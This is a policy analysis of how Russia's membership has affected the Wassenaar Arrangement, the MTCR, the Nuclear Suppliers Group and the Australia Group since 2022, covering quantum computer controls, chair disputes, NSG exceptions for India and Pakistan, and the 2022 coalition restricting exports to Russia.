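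The Commission issued its annual update of the common list on 8 September 2025, adding quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, advanced computing chips and additive manufacturing machines. It also covered peptide synthesisers, though these appear to fall under the Australia Group, where Russia has no seat. The European Parliament had until 8 November to object, and the new controls took effect late that year. Items from outside the regimes' agreed lists have their own numbers, known as the "500 series". Britain, which had introduced its own controls in 2024, brought its list broadly into line on 16 December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

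The Commission's account of the next update, in September 2026, seems to explain how it did this without the authority it said it lacked. As The Brussels Times reports, that update reflected the regimes' decisions and also "additional commitments accepted by EU Member States within the Wassenaar Arrangement". On this reading, Russia can stop Wassenaar from adopting a control, but other members can still commit themselves to one, and the Commission may then write that commitment into EU law. It is unclear whether this argument would survive a lawsuit from an exporter that had lost a contract.

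The 2026 update used the same route to add machines for developing and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, equipment for cleaning single wafers, and some additional advanced computing chips and assemblies.

### The delay for quantum computers

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | United States proposes a classification for quantum computers |
| May 2023 | Spain adopts a national control |
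| Late 2023 | Russia blocks the proposal at Wassenaar |
| February to July 2024 | France, Britain, Canada and Germany adopt national controls |
| September 2024 | United States and Japan adopt theirs |
| September 2025 | European Commission adds quantum computers to the EU list |
| December 2025 | Wassenaar plenary ends, still with no entry for quantum computers |

How much delay Russia caused depends on how quickly each government would have acted on a Wassenaar agreement. When members agreed to control chip-design software in December 2021, the United States published its rule eight months later. It published its quantum rule nine months after the plenary where Russia blocked the text, so the veto caused practically no delay in the United States.

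The EU added quantum computers to its common list about a year later than it presumably would have if Wassenaar had agreed on them in 2023. It updated the list to match the regimes' decisions on 5 September 2024, but didn't add quantum computers until 8 September 2025. Several EU countries had national controls during that year, so the exposure was greatest in the countries that didn't.

By the end of 2025 at least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members controlled quantum computers: the 26 that belong to the EU, plus the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway. Members outside this group, such as India and Türkiye, have made no commitment under Wassenaar to do so, and for them the delay has no end date. Wassenaar's list still omits quantum computers, so copying it won't lead non-members to control them, although copying the EU's list now will.

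The uneven coverage is less damaging for this technology than it sounds, because the makers of the most important parts are mostly in the countries that acted. The exceptions are in materials, where Russia and China can both produce some of the purified silicon that certain quantum chips require.

The controls also have the drawback of giving Chinese firms a reason to build their own equipment. Chinese organisations began factory production of their own dilution refrigerators within two years of the initial controls, according to The Quantum Insider. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes that the controls have sped up the growth of a Chinese supply chain. An agreement in 2023 might have closed the Finnish gap sooner, but it would have given Chinese firms the same incentive.

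### A successor, or the old forum

Calls to replace Wassenaar began soon after the invasion. SIPRI cites "COCOM's daughter?", a May 2022 article by Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, as part of this debate. Critics pointed to the speed and breadth of the new Western trade restrictions on Russia. They argued that if like-minded governments could coordinate those restrictions in weeks, they could surely build a standing regime that kept up with technology.

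Junusova and Reinsch agree that Wassenaar is too slow, but they are more cautious about replacing it. Besides the problems with national laws, they expect European governments to resist a new group that openly targets China, because those governments fear for their trade and investment there. This weakens any comparison with CoCom, which lasted because its members agreed on who the adversary was. Members of a successor might agree quite easily to target Russia, but they would start out disputing the group's purpose if it were aimed at China.

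For now, experts reportedly see licence exceptions for countries with equivalent controls as the more flexible option, and the system already works as an informal regime. Another reported option for the longer run is to form smaller groups modelled on the G7 that include technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Small groups can decide faster and share information more freely. But according to CSIS, fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight, and a small group would do little about those 150.

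SIPRI argues that the Wassenaar Arrangement still does work nobody else has taken over. Its experts assess new technologies, its members compare their experience of licensing, and states far beyond the membership use its list. In June 2026 SIPRI argued that proposals for alternatives had won little support, and that this showed how hard the existing regimes were to replace. It also thinks critics confuse Wassenaar's purpose, which is to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms whoever the buyer is, with that of many of the proposed successors, which is to hold back a rival.

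So far the record supports SIPRI on the practical point. The quantum computer controls began as a text discussed in Wassenaar, and governments could copy one another so closely because their experts had already argued over the details. The EU's 2026 update suggests that members were still reaching understandings there in 2025, two years after the first quantum veto. If a group of members had abandoned the forum in 2022, they would have had to rebuild that process elsewhere.

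But Russia takes part in these discussions. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* says Russia reportedly uses the regime's information sharing to collect intelligence. Even an honest technical discussion shows Moscow which items other governments may soon restrict, perhaps years in advance, which gives Russia time to stock up. The other members could avoid this by drafting the most sensitive texts among themselves and bringing only the rest to Vienna, but the more they do so, the weaker SIPRI's case for the old forum becomes.

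The argument also assumes that the United States, which made the blocked quantum proposals, keeps taking part. The Commerce Department limited travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and reportedly "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments", according to SIPRI. That hurts the workaround as well as the regime, because American officials have to judge whether a partner's control on each item is equivalent to their own before the licence exception can cover it. They can do some of this by email, but they have to negotiate new controls.

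Washington still has some interest in coordinating with allies. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to keep quantum technology from adversaries and to coordinate export controls with allies, and the United States has promoted a Quantum Development Group of 13 countries that deals with supply chains, research and investment security. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, is intended to bring partners' exports of chipmaking equipment under American restrictions. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect such an effort to fail unless Washington resumes negotiations with the partner governments.

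## The Missile Technology Control Regime with Russia in the chair

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it was chairing the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It had taken over the rotating post less than five months earlier at a plenary in Sochi, where its deputy foreign minister called for an inclusive dialogue on missiles, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. Ukraine is also a member, but the MTCR's guidelines cover exports, so Russia didn't break them by firing missiles at Ukraine or by later importing more from North Korea. The regime's published account of its procedures mentions no way to replace a chair mid-term.

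### Five visits in the regime's name

Most of the other members, which the MTCR calls partners, stopped working with the Russian chair. So did the chairs of the regime's three expert groups, according to Brockmann. One group reviews the control list, another compares experience of licensing and enforcement, and the third exchanges information about missile programmes.

Part of the chair's job is to visit governments outside the regime, explain its controls and encourage them to adopt the list. Russia continued this outreach largely alone. Its officials visited Belarus on 2–3 March 2022, the United Arab Emirates on 24 May, Vietnam on 26–27 May, Mexico on 24 August and Pakistan in September. They announced the trips on the MTCR chair's official Twitter account.

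The first trip stands out because Russian troops had entered Ukraine from Belarus only the week before. The others were less unusual, and MTCR delegations had visited Pakistan in 2017 and 2018 under other chairs. The visits gave Russia no power over the list or another country's licences, but they let it appear as the representative of 35 states, most of which were by then imposing sanctions on it. They probably damaged the regime's reputation more than its controls. In December 2022 SIPRI advised the MTCR to keep its website and the chair's Twitter account consistent, which was sensible because the account passes to a different government with each new chair.

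### Why the experts could carry on

The technical experts kept exchanging views throughout Russia's term, partly because their papers don't go through the chair. The MTCR has no secretariat, and France's foreign ministry is its permanent point of contact. The ministry distributes the working papers and hosts monthly meetings in Paris, which officials from the members' capitals sometimes join. France also receives declarations from states that want to become adherents.

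The experts who review the list also have their own co-chairs. *Missile Technology Control Regime*, a New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade newsletter from the country's term as chair, describes this group as the one that agrees to new items. The group kept working through the pandemic. Partners could therefore boycott Russia without giving up the work they valued most.

France is the permanent point of contact, so the partners don't have to agree on a new one every year. (The Australia Group goes further and has Australia as its permanent chair.) But a permanent office would be more dangerous than a rotating one if its holder turned hostile. A hostile point of contact could delay papers or leave some governments off the distribution list, and the other partners couldn't wait for a fixed term to end. They could presumably email one another, but they would have to set up a new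 channel in the middle of a crisis.

### A chair without a successor

All the partners, including Russia, attended the next plenary in Montreux in October 2022, where Switzerland took over the chair. The Swiss government admitted that recent events had made consensus harder, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland replaces Russia as chair of ballistic missile body*. The partners made a few editorial changes and clarifications to the list. They also adopted a message for the regime's thirty-fifth anniversary but couldn't agree on the usual public statement, evidently because it was easier to agree on the regime's general principles than on how to describe the past year. The public statements often deal with current events, and the one in 2019 had accompanied talks about North Korea's compliance with UN resolutions.

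On 31 March 2023 the partners unanimously approved Brazil's candidate to chair the regime for 2023–2024, Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced. Brazil took over at the plenary in Rio de Janeiro that autumn, having already become chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in July. It probably got both jobs because few states seemed acceptable to Russia. The partners also failed to agree on a public statement in Rio, and they appear not to have agreed on who would chair the MTCR in 2024–25, according to Brockmann and Héau.

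Brazil seems to have stayed in the chair ever since, and the regime seems to have held no plenary after Rio. In July 2026 the MTCR's *Our Mission* page still listed Brazil as the current chair, "since November 2023", and the regime's list of plenaries ended with Rio. By then the gap was two years and eight months. The partners had skipped years before, including 2010, 2018 and 2020, but they had never gone much more than two years without a plenary.

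It is unclear who rejected whom. Russia is the obvious suspect, but it accepted Italy, Japan and South Korea as chairs of Wassenaar, so it doesn't veto every country that imposes sanctions on it. Western governments may also have objected to candidates whom Moscow liked. The Nuclear Suppliers Group avoided the problem by passing its chair from Argentina to Brazil, then to South Africa and back to Argentina, according to its statement to a conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty's members. The MTCR has fewer members to choose from, but they include Argentina and South Africa.

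Under the MTCR's procedures, the country that hosts a plenary chairs the regime until the next one. This has prevented a vacancy, since Brazil can remain chair while the other partners argue. But the same rule could have left Russia in the chair in 2022 if Russia had refused to accept a successor. Fortunately for the other partners, Russia let Switzerland take over.

The chair can change hands without a plenary. In his *Address by Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation* at Sochi, Ryabkov (2021) thanked Austria as the previous chair, although Austria isn't on the regime's list of plenary hosts. The partners evidently passed on the job during the pandemic, when they couldn't hold a normal plenary. They could presumably replace Brazil in the same way if they agreed on a name.

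The control list does not depend on plenaries either. The experts revised it in May 2019, five months before that year's plenary, and again in March 2024, after the Rio meeting. The 2024 revision changed a single technical note about iron alloys, according to NTI. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the EU still relied on that version for its own list in November 2025.

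The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes across the regimes in 2024. SIPRI reports that Russia also vetoes new items in the MTCR. Some technical work has continued. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Wassenaar's experts stayed in informal contact with the MTCR about list questions in 2025.

### How much power a chair needs

An export control regime needs someone to call meetings, circulate papers, run discussions and speak to outsiders. The MTCR's experience suggests that only speaking to outsiders has to involve the chair much, and that this is also where a hostile chair can do the most harm. A regime could, for example, require the chair to get approval from the heads of its expert groups before making official visits. This would have stopped the trip to Belarus, or at least made it clear that Russia was visiting on its own behalf.

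Partners have also shared the chair, as Ireland and Iceland did in 2017–18, according to Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. If Russia had shared the chair in 2022, the other partners could have worked with its co-chair and ignored Russia. But sharing does little to help partners choose the next chair, because they then have to agree on two countries.

SIPRI suggested in December 2022 that the partners explore qualified majority voting for a limited set of decisions, which it didn't specify. Under this rule, a proposal passes with a fixed share of the votes above half. Choosing a chair would be a good place to start, since the choice doesn't oblige any government to control anything. Qualified majority voting would be useful even without a hostile member, because friendly governments also use their vetoes to bargain. In October 2015, Italy vetoed India's application to join, then dropped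 its objection the following year after what NTI calls a "deal".

As at Wassenaar, though, changing the decision rule would need Russia's consent. A new body could avoid the problem by setting the order in which members take the chair from the start, and letting the next in line take over if most members refuse to work with the current chair.

### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The MTCR's strictest rule covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The seven founding governments chose these figures in the 1980s as their definition of a nuclear-capable missile. These systems and their major subsystems belong to Category I of the control list. Category II contains less sensitive systems and many components, materials and technologies.

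Partners have agreed to an "unconditional strong presumption of denial" for Category I exports, so officials should approve them only on "rare occasions". The guidelines prohibit all exports of the technology for producing Category I systems. Officials review Category II exports case by case, unless the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction, in which case the strong presumption of denial also applies.

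A presumption is weaker than a ban, and the exporting government decides what counts as a rare occasion. When it handles an application, it also decides which category the item belongs to. The other partners can complain about its decisions but can't veto them.

### American drones and an unchanged list

Large military drones fit awkwardly into this system. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry far more than 500 kilograms over far more than 300 kilometres, so it falls into the same category as a ballistic missile. But it flies slowly, returns to base and does much the same work as a crewed aircraft, which the MTCR doesn't control. China, which isn't a partner, was selling armed drones to countries that Washington had turned down. American manufacturers had a reasonable complaint, and the United States tried to persuade its partners to relax the rule.

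The partners didn't reach consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II items even if they met the Category I thresholds. American officials could then consider each sale on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. SIPRI called this a "unilateral reinterpretation" of the guidelines and said it had caused controversy.

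The United States loosened its export reviews further in 2025. On 3 January President Biden ordered more flexible case-by-case review for certain Category I military exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. In September the second Trump administration said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed combat aircraft.

None of these decisions changed the control list. Large drones remained in Category I, but the United States, which makes many of them, gradually stopped applying the presumption of denial. The United States was not hostile to the regime, and NTI describes it as the "most ardent" participant, the one that backs the rules with its own sanctions law. Its reading of the drone rule may be the better policy. But after adopting that reading, the United States will find it harder to object when Russia interprets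 the rules to suit itself.

The consensus rule made the reinterpretation more tempting, because a government needed 34 others to agree before it could amend the drone rule but could reinterpret it alone. Russia's veto has made amendment even harder since 2022, so other partners may also be tempted to reinterpret rules they find inconvenient.

Chip controls could erode in the same way. Governments also define advanced chips by numerical limits, and an exporting state could keep an agreed limit in place while treating a particular chip more leniently. Other members wouldn't learn of this from denial notices, which don't report approvals. They would need notice of the approvals, with the exporter's reasons, to find out that it had changed how it applied the limit.

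## Nuclear Suppliers Group members that exported against its rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991, according to its own history in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) document *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). IAEA inspectors carry out checks, called safeguards, to verify that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

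At first a supplier only had to make sure that safeguards covered what it sold, so a buyer could run an inspected reactor alongside an uninspected weapons programme. In 1992 the members agreed to sell the goods on their "trigger list", such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The rule therefore applied to India and Pakistan despite their bombs, and neither would open its weapons programme to inspectors.

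The 1992 rule should have ended most nuclear trade with both countries. But it had exceptions for safety and for older agreements, and each exporter could judge for itself whether an exception applied.

### Fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur power station in western India has two American-built reactors, which the United States supplied with fuel until 1980. In August 2000 Russia agreed to supply low-enriched uranium for them. Tarapur had been under inspection since 1994, but India had other nuclear sites without safeguards, so the 1992 rule applied. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*, Russia argued that the fuel was essential for the reactors' "safe operation".

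The guidelines contain a safety exception. The text in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) allows a sale "only in exceptional cases", if it is essential for the safe operation of an existing facility and safeguards apply there. The supplier should inform the other members and consult them "if appropriate", but the clause doesn't require them to agree that there is a danger.

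At a meeting in December 2000, the "overwhelming majority" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 39 members expressed strong concern about Russia's planned shipment of uranium fuel to India, according to *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker, 2001). Russia shipped the fuel anyway. In February 2001, the US State Department called the shipment a violation and joined other suppliers in asking Russia to cancel the arrangement.

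The objectors had the better argument. A reactor that runs short of fuel can normally shut down, which stops its electricity output but isn't dangerous in itself. If a fuel shortage were enough to invoke the exception, almost any operating reactor would qualify, and the 1992 rule would do little to restrict fuel exports.

But they could do little more than protest. The group doesn't vote on individual licences. Its procedure for violations deals with buyers that break their promises, and its guidelines set no penalty for suppliers. The toughest response the procedure mentions is ending nuclear exports to the buyer, but most suppliers were already refusing to sell to India, so they had nothing left to withhold. The United States could still press Russia directly, and it promised to bring up Russian technology exports in their bilateral talks.

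Russia used the safety exception for Tarapur again in 2006. By then the United States was negotiating its own nuclear deal with India. Rediff reported that a State Department spokesman acknowledged India's need for fuel. But according to Dawn, Washington wanted Russia to wait until India had fulfilled its obligations under the American deal. India replied that Russia had notified the group and broken no rule.

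### Old agreements and new reactors

The 1992 rule also exempts agreements and contracts from before 3 April 1992. Russia relied on this exemption to sell India two large reactors at Kudankulam, citing a 1988 Soviet agreement to build them. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States objected that the Soviet Union and India had reached an understanding in 1988 but had signed no official agreement and exchanged no money. Russia later built both reactors.

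For a state that joined later, the rule covers only agreements it made after it began to follow the guidelines. When China joined in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second. It has since built two more at Chashma and two near Karachi, and began work on a fifth Chashma reactor at the end of 2024.

China has mostly defended its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in public as peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with its obligations. Its legal argument, as usually reported, is that a nuclear cooperation agreement from before 2004 covers the later reactors. The United States rejected this in 2010, saying that China had declared specific projects when it joined the group and that any others needed the whole group's consent.

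China has some basis for its position, because the clause for late joiners refers to "agreements" and doesn't say whether a general promise to cooperate is enough. But if it is, a government could sign one broad agreement before joining and sell reactors under it indefinitely. This reading would even cover the Karachi reactors, which are more than three times as powerful as the early Chashma units and use a design that didn't exist when China joined in 2004. China can hardly have had a contract for them then.

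Other members could ask China to explain its exports, but they had no vote on them. They could also cite the guidelines, under which suppliers with exempt agreements should "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of full safeguards, but China could claim to be doing so. Pakistan had little reason to accept inspections of its weapons programme while China kept supplying reactors.

A list of the exempt deliveries, like the one Russia gave Washington for its arms contracts with Iran, would have prevented much of this dispute. An agreement on chips would need a similar list, with quantities and delivery dates, because otherwise a general promise to supply a data centre could cover every later generation of processor.

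### The waiver for India

The United States instead asked the NSG for a new exception when it wanted to trade with India. The two governments announced their plan for civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005, and Congress amended American law the following year. The United States still needed the exception because India refused safeguards on its military facilities and no existing exception covered the planned trade.

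The United States argued that India had earned special treatment. India had agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. It had also promised to give inspectors wider access, strengthen its export controls, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty banning the production of material for bombs.

A Nuclear Suppliers Group meeting on 21–22 August 2008 about a waiver for India ended without agreement. Fandom's wiki article *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists Austria, Switzerland, Norway, Ireland and New Zealand among the countries with reservations. They were reluctant to reward a state that had stayed outside the NPT, and some wanted the waiver to end automatically if India tested another bomb.

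Unlike the objectors to the Tarapur shipment, these governments had a veto. But using it meant defying the United States, which lobbied them heavily, and other large suppliers that hoped to sell to India. They dropped their opposition in early September.

The waiver lets members sell trigger-list items to India for civilian facilities under safeguards. Members must report the sales they approve and consult one another regularly, and the group says these consultations have taken place at every regular meeting since. The objectors didn't get an automatic end to trade after an Indian nuclear test. Members can call a meeting instead, but any joint response would again need consensus. Each government could still stop its own exports.

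The United States followed the rules by getting every member's consent to a waiver for India. But the waiver was a large exception for a country it wanted as a partner, and this made it harder for the United States to object when China made an exception for Pakistan without asking the group. The waiver also legitimised the kind of Russian fuel sale to India that Washington had called a violation in 2001.

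### India's application

NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* traces the group's consensus rule for admitting new members to a 1993 meeting in Lucerne. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both bids have failed because the two countries are outside the NPT.

China has been the most prominent opponent of India's admission. It argues that new members should belong to the NPT, and that the group should agree on criteria for all states outside the treaty before it considers any one of them. The group's admissions guidance only lists membership of the NPT or an equivalent agreement among the "factors" that members should consider. India's supporters also point out that France belonged to the group for years before it joined the treaty in 1992. China replies that France was a founder, so the group never had to admit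 it.

China's objection to admitting India, which is outside the NPT, is reasonable in principle, and several other members reportedly had doubts in 2016. But it is hard to reconcile with China's supply of reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. India joined the other three regimes between 2016 and 2018, and China belongs to none of them. This suggests that China's veto is a major reason India remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although the NPT is also less central to groups that control missiles, chemicals or conventional arms.

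The United States still publicly supported India's application in June 2023, as Brockmann and Héau note. The group has admitted no new members since 2013, and its members have spent years discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT, as a 2022 statement reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026) puts it.

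The waiver limits what India loses by being outside the group, because it already gives India access to nuclear trade. China can't cancel the waiver alone, since changes to the guidelines need unanimous consent. But India has no vote, and as a member it could block new rules and keep Pakistan out, which gives China a practical reason to insist on common criteria for both countries.

### Plenaries without statements

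The NSG's members issued no joint statement in 2022 or 2023, but at the 2022 plenary in Warsaw they agreed to revise the group's background document. It still included the sentence "At the conclusion of each Plenary meeting, the NSG issues a public statement." The 2026 edition leaves it out.

Technical work continued. In 2022 the members made two small changes to the group's dual-use list to align the controls on certain metal-forming machines with those on gas centrifuges, because the machines can make centrifuge rotors.

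The changes in 2023 were larger. Members expanded the trigger list to include equipment for new ways of making heavy water, which some reactors need. They also relaxed the controls on heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, which now apply only to material for use in reactors.

The group made further changes to its lists after its 2024 and 2025 plenaries, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026). In 2024 it completed a five-year review of enrichment technology, which found no need to change the special arrangements for new enrichment methods. The 2025 change was to the entry for turboexpanders, which cool gas by letting it expand. Members adjusted the temperature range to match how the machines operate and added helium, according to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

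This record is better than the MTCR's but still modest. Russia has vetoed new entries here too, and the public can see the changes that passed but not the proposals that members dropped because they expected a veto.

### Why the members still agree on some things

Russia and China have good reasons to want few new nuclear powers. They are among the five states whose weapons the NPT recognises, and both sell reactors, so they benefit from rules that also bind their competitors. In 2026 Russia's UN mission described the NSG as practical proof that states can agree on nuclear export controls, but warned against "unfounded restrictions" on trade. SIPRI notes that China says it "actively participates" in revising the lists, while criticising export controls at the UN.

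Such statements are easy to make, so the group's origin is better evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote nuclear export guidelines together in the 1970s, while CoCom was keeping other Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Rivals can evidently share an interest in stopping third countries from getting the bomb. But the group was then inactive for thirteen years, so its early history is little evidence of whether the two rivals could have kept the rules up to date. Tarapur and Chashma show that Russia and China will put a favoured customer ahead of the shared interest.

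Most of the recent changes were also narrow, which helped them pass. Few governments have a reason to fight over a centrifuge rotor's diameter, and some of the changes made trade easier. But Russia also let narrow changes through at Wassenaar while it blocked controls on quantum computers. Narrowness helps explain which proposals succeed, but not why the NSG has done better than the MTCR, where the changes were just as technical.

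The IAEA's role as publisher probably matters less. The NSG posts its list changes on its own website every year and sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years, most recently in April 2026. Each member can act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA's version. The agency circulates the text at the group's request and doesn't help members agree on it. But publication gives other countries an official text to copy, which stays available if the group stops meeting. The original guidelines remained in place throughout the group's inactive years.

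The Zangger Committee, an older group that interprets the NPT's export rules, also decides by consensus, and its 39 members include the United States, Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and China. In November 2025 it limited its controls on heavy water to reactor use, much as the NSG had done two years earlier. Nuclear controls therefore seem easier to keep up to date than missile controls, even when the same adversaries are members. But both nuclear groups cover a narrow range of items, publish through the IAEA and rely on its inspectors, and it is unclear which of these matters most.

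The inspections better explain why the 1992 rule still works than why members can agree on list changes. An exporter doesn't need intelligence from Russia or China to find out whether a buyer has accepted full safeguards. The IAEA's board decides by vote whether a country is in breach, so no single member can veto the finding. The NSG's guidelines then call for an extraordinary plenary within a month. Even if that meeting ends in deadlock, each supplier knows about the breach and can stop its own sales.

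Inspections cannot stop a supplier from breaking the group's rules, however. Tarapur was under safeguards when Russia sent the fuel, and so were the Chinese reactors that Pakistan brought into operation. Chip exporters don't even have inspections to help them. No international inspectorate checks what buyers do with their data centres, so exporters have to rely on their own investigations and on what other governments are willing to tell them.

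## The Australia Group and the 2022 coalition, two sets of controls without Russia

The Australia Group works much like the three regimes that include Russia, and it also decides by consensus. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Russia isn't a member, but 40 of the group's 42 member states also belong to Wassenaar. Wassenaar also has Russia and South Africa, while the Australia Group has Cyprus, Iceland and, as a member in its own right, the European Union. The group is therefore the nearest existing thing to the "Wassenaar minus one" that American and European officials discussed in 2024.

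| Regime | Plenary statements since 2022 | Changes to the lists | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Every year | New items in 2022, 2023 and 2025, updates in 2024 and 2026 | Always Australia |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Every year, in the chair's name | Every year to 2025, but Russia vetoed some additions | A different state each year |
| NSG | None in 2022 or 2023 | Mostly small changes every year to 2025 | Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, then Argentina again |
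| MTCR | No agreed statement, and no plenary after 2023 | Editorial changes in 2022, one technical note in 2024 | Switzerland, then Brazil since 2023 |

*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) finds that, of all the regimes, the Australia Group has shown "the most consistent ability to find consensus" on list changes. It reports that in 2022 the group's members added four marine toxins to their lists and removed cholera toxin. In 2024 they revised their criteria for listing items.

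The group's procedures help a little. Licensing officials can usually change the lists at their own meeting, without sending the decision to the plenary. Between plenaries, members have occasionally used a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. This saves time when members are on good terms, but a hostile member could still block a proposal by objecting by email. Because Australia is the permanent chair, members don't have to find a candidate each year. However, this also leaves one government to run the secretariat and the expert groups, and Brockmann sees a risk that the others will become complacent.

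### What the group said about the war

At its July 2022 plenary, the Australia Group (2022) recalled a UN resolution that had "deplored in the strongest terms" Russia's aggression against Ukraine. This is milder than condemning the invasion directly. It may have been the most India would accept, since India had abstained on the resolution.

The Australia Group's language then became harsher. The Australia Group (2023) "strongly condemned" Russia's unsubstantiated claims about chemical and biological weapons, including some against Ukraine and the United States. A year later, the Australia Group (2024) condemned Russian threats to use such weapons.

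In July 2025 the Australia Group dropped its reference to Russia's aggression. The Australia Group (2025) deplored the use of riot control agents as a weapon against Ukraine without saying who had used them. But for the first time since the invasion, it named Russia, alongside Iran and North Korea, as a country whose chemical and biological activities caused concern. In June 2026 it went further and linked Russia to the nerve-agent poisonings of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and of the Skripals, a former Russian spy and his daughter.

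The members had stopped commenting on the invasion in general and focused on the weapons the group exists to control. They did so in the year American policy towards Russia changed, though the statements don't show who wanted the new wording. The chair issues these statements, but in practice all members have always agreed on the text, so any one of them can probably get a sentence removed, even with Russia outside the group.

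### How far the comparison goes

The Australia Group shows that consensus among some forty governments can still work after 2022. Its members can also discuss Russia's weapons programmes and Russian buyers without a Russian delegate present, which Wassenaar's members cannot do at their meetings in Vienna.

It is much harder to say how much of the difference is due to Russia. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, so the Australia Group's members start from a rule that nearly every government accepts. No similar treaty bans quantum computers or chipmaking machines, which many governments want their own firms to sell. Few companies lose money when officials add four marine toxins to a control list. Comparing the number of changes to each regime's lists doesn't help either, because Wassenaar's lists are far broader.

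The Australia Group is also slow, even without Russia. It meets at most twice a year, and Brockmann notes that it has had no major reform in ten years, although some analysts had expected more from such like-minded members. Outside observers complain that it, like the other regimes, is late to control emerging technologies. Removing Russia from Wassenaar would probably restore a regime that takes years to reach agreement.

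Russia's absence has not made the group more attractive to outsiders either. No state has joined since India in 2018. Albania and Montenegro became adherents in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan in 2015. China sponsored UN resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that many states saw as criticism of the regimes. None of the group's members voted for them, but Kazakhstan, then its only adherent, voted for all three.

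### A coalition in weeks

By the time the Australia Group met in July 2022, many of its members had already restricted exports to Russia together, outside any regime. This coalition consisted of the United States, the EU and ten like-minded states, and SIPRI describes its restrictions as the widest on any major industrialised state since the Cold War. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a series from the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, lists the ten states as Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan.

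Singapore and Taiwan belong to none of the four regimes. Taiwan could hardly join one, because few governments recognise it as a state. But its participation matters a great deal for chip controls, and a coalition could include it without settling the question of statehood.

The United States gave its partners a reason to adopt similar controls quickly. On 24 February 2022 it extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, so many foreign firms needed an American licence to export them. It exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls, and firms there needed only their own government's permission. South Korea wasn't on the first list of exempt countries and got its exemption in early March, after promising matching controls. The United States made much the same offer in 2024 with its licence exception for quantum computers.

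Brockmann reports that the coalition based its lists partly on the regimes' lists, and most of its members already had those entries in their laws. Russia had helped to approve the Wassenaar lists, which now defined some of what it could not buy. The coalition then added many parts that no export control had covered before.

National law was a bigger obstacle. In *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (June 2023), Wolf and Weinstein point out that most allied governments' export control laws let them do little more than apply the regimes' lists, and generally don't let them control unlisted goods for one country. Sanctions law does allow this, because sanctions are meant to change a single state's behaviour, whereas export controls traditionally apply to every buyer. The EU added its restrictions to its existing sanctions on Russia, which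 bind all 27 members at once.

### From wreckage to a list

Investigators took apart Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine and identified many of the components as ordinary civilian electronics. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan used these findings to draw up the Common High Priority list, which covers 50 types of goods in six tiers.

Tier 1 consists of integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and cannot make itself. Only a few manufacturers can supply them. The other tiers include radio and navigation electronics, bearings, optical parts, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

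The list identifies goods by customs code, while the regimes' lists mostly use technical limits. A customs officer or a bank can therefore check a shipment without an engineer's help. The codes are crude, and a single one covers processors and controllers from the cheapest to the most advanced. That breadth is mostly an advantage here, because a missile can use an ordinary chip.

### What happened to the trade

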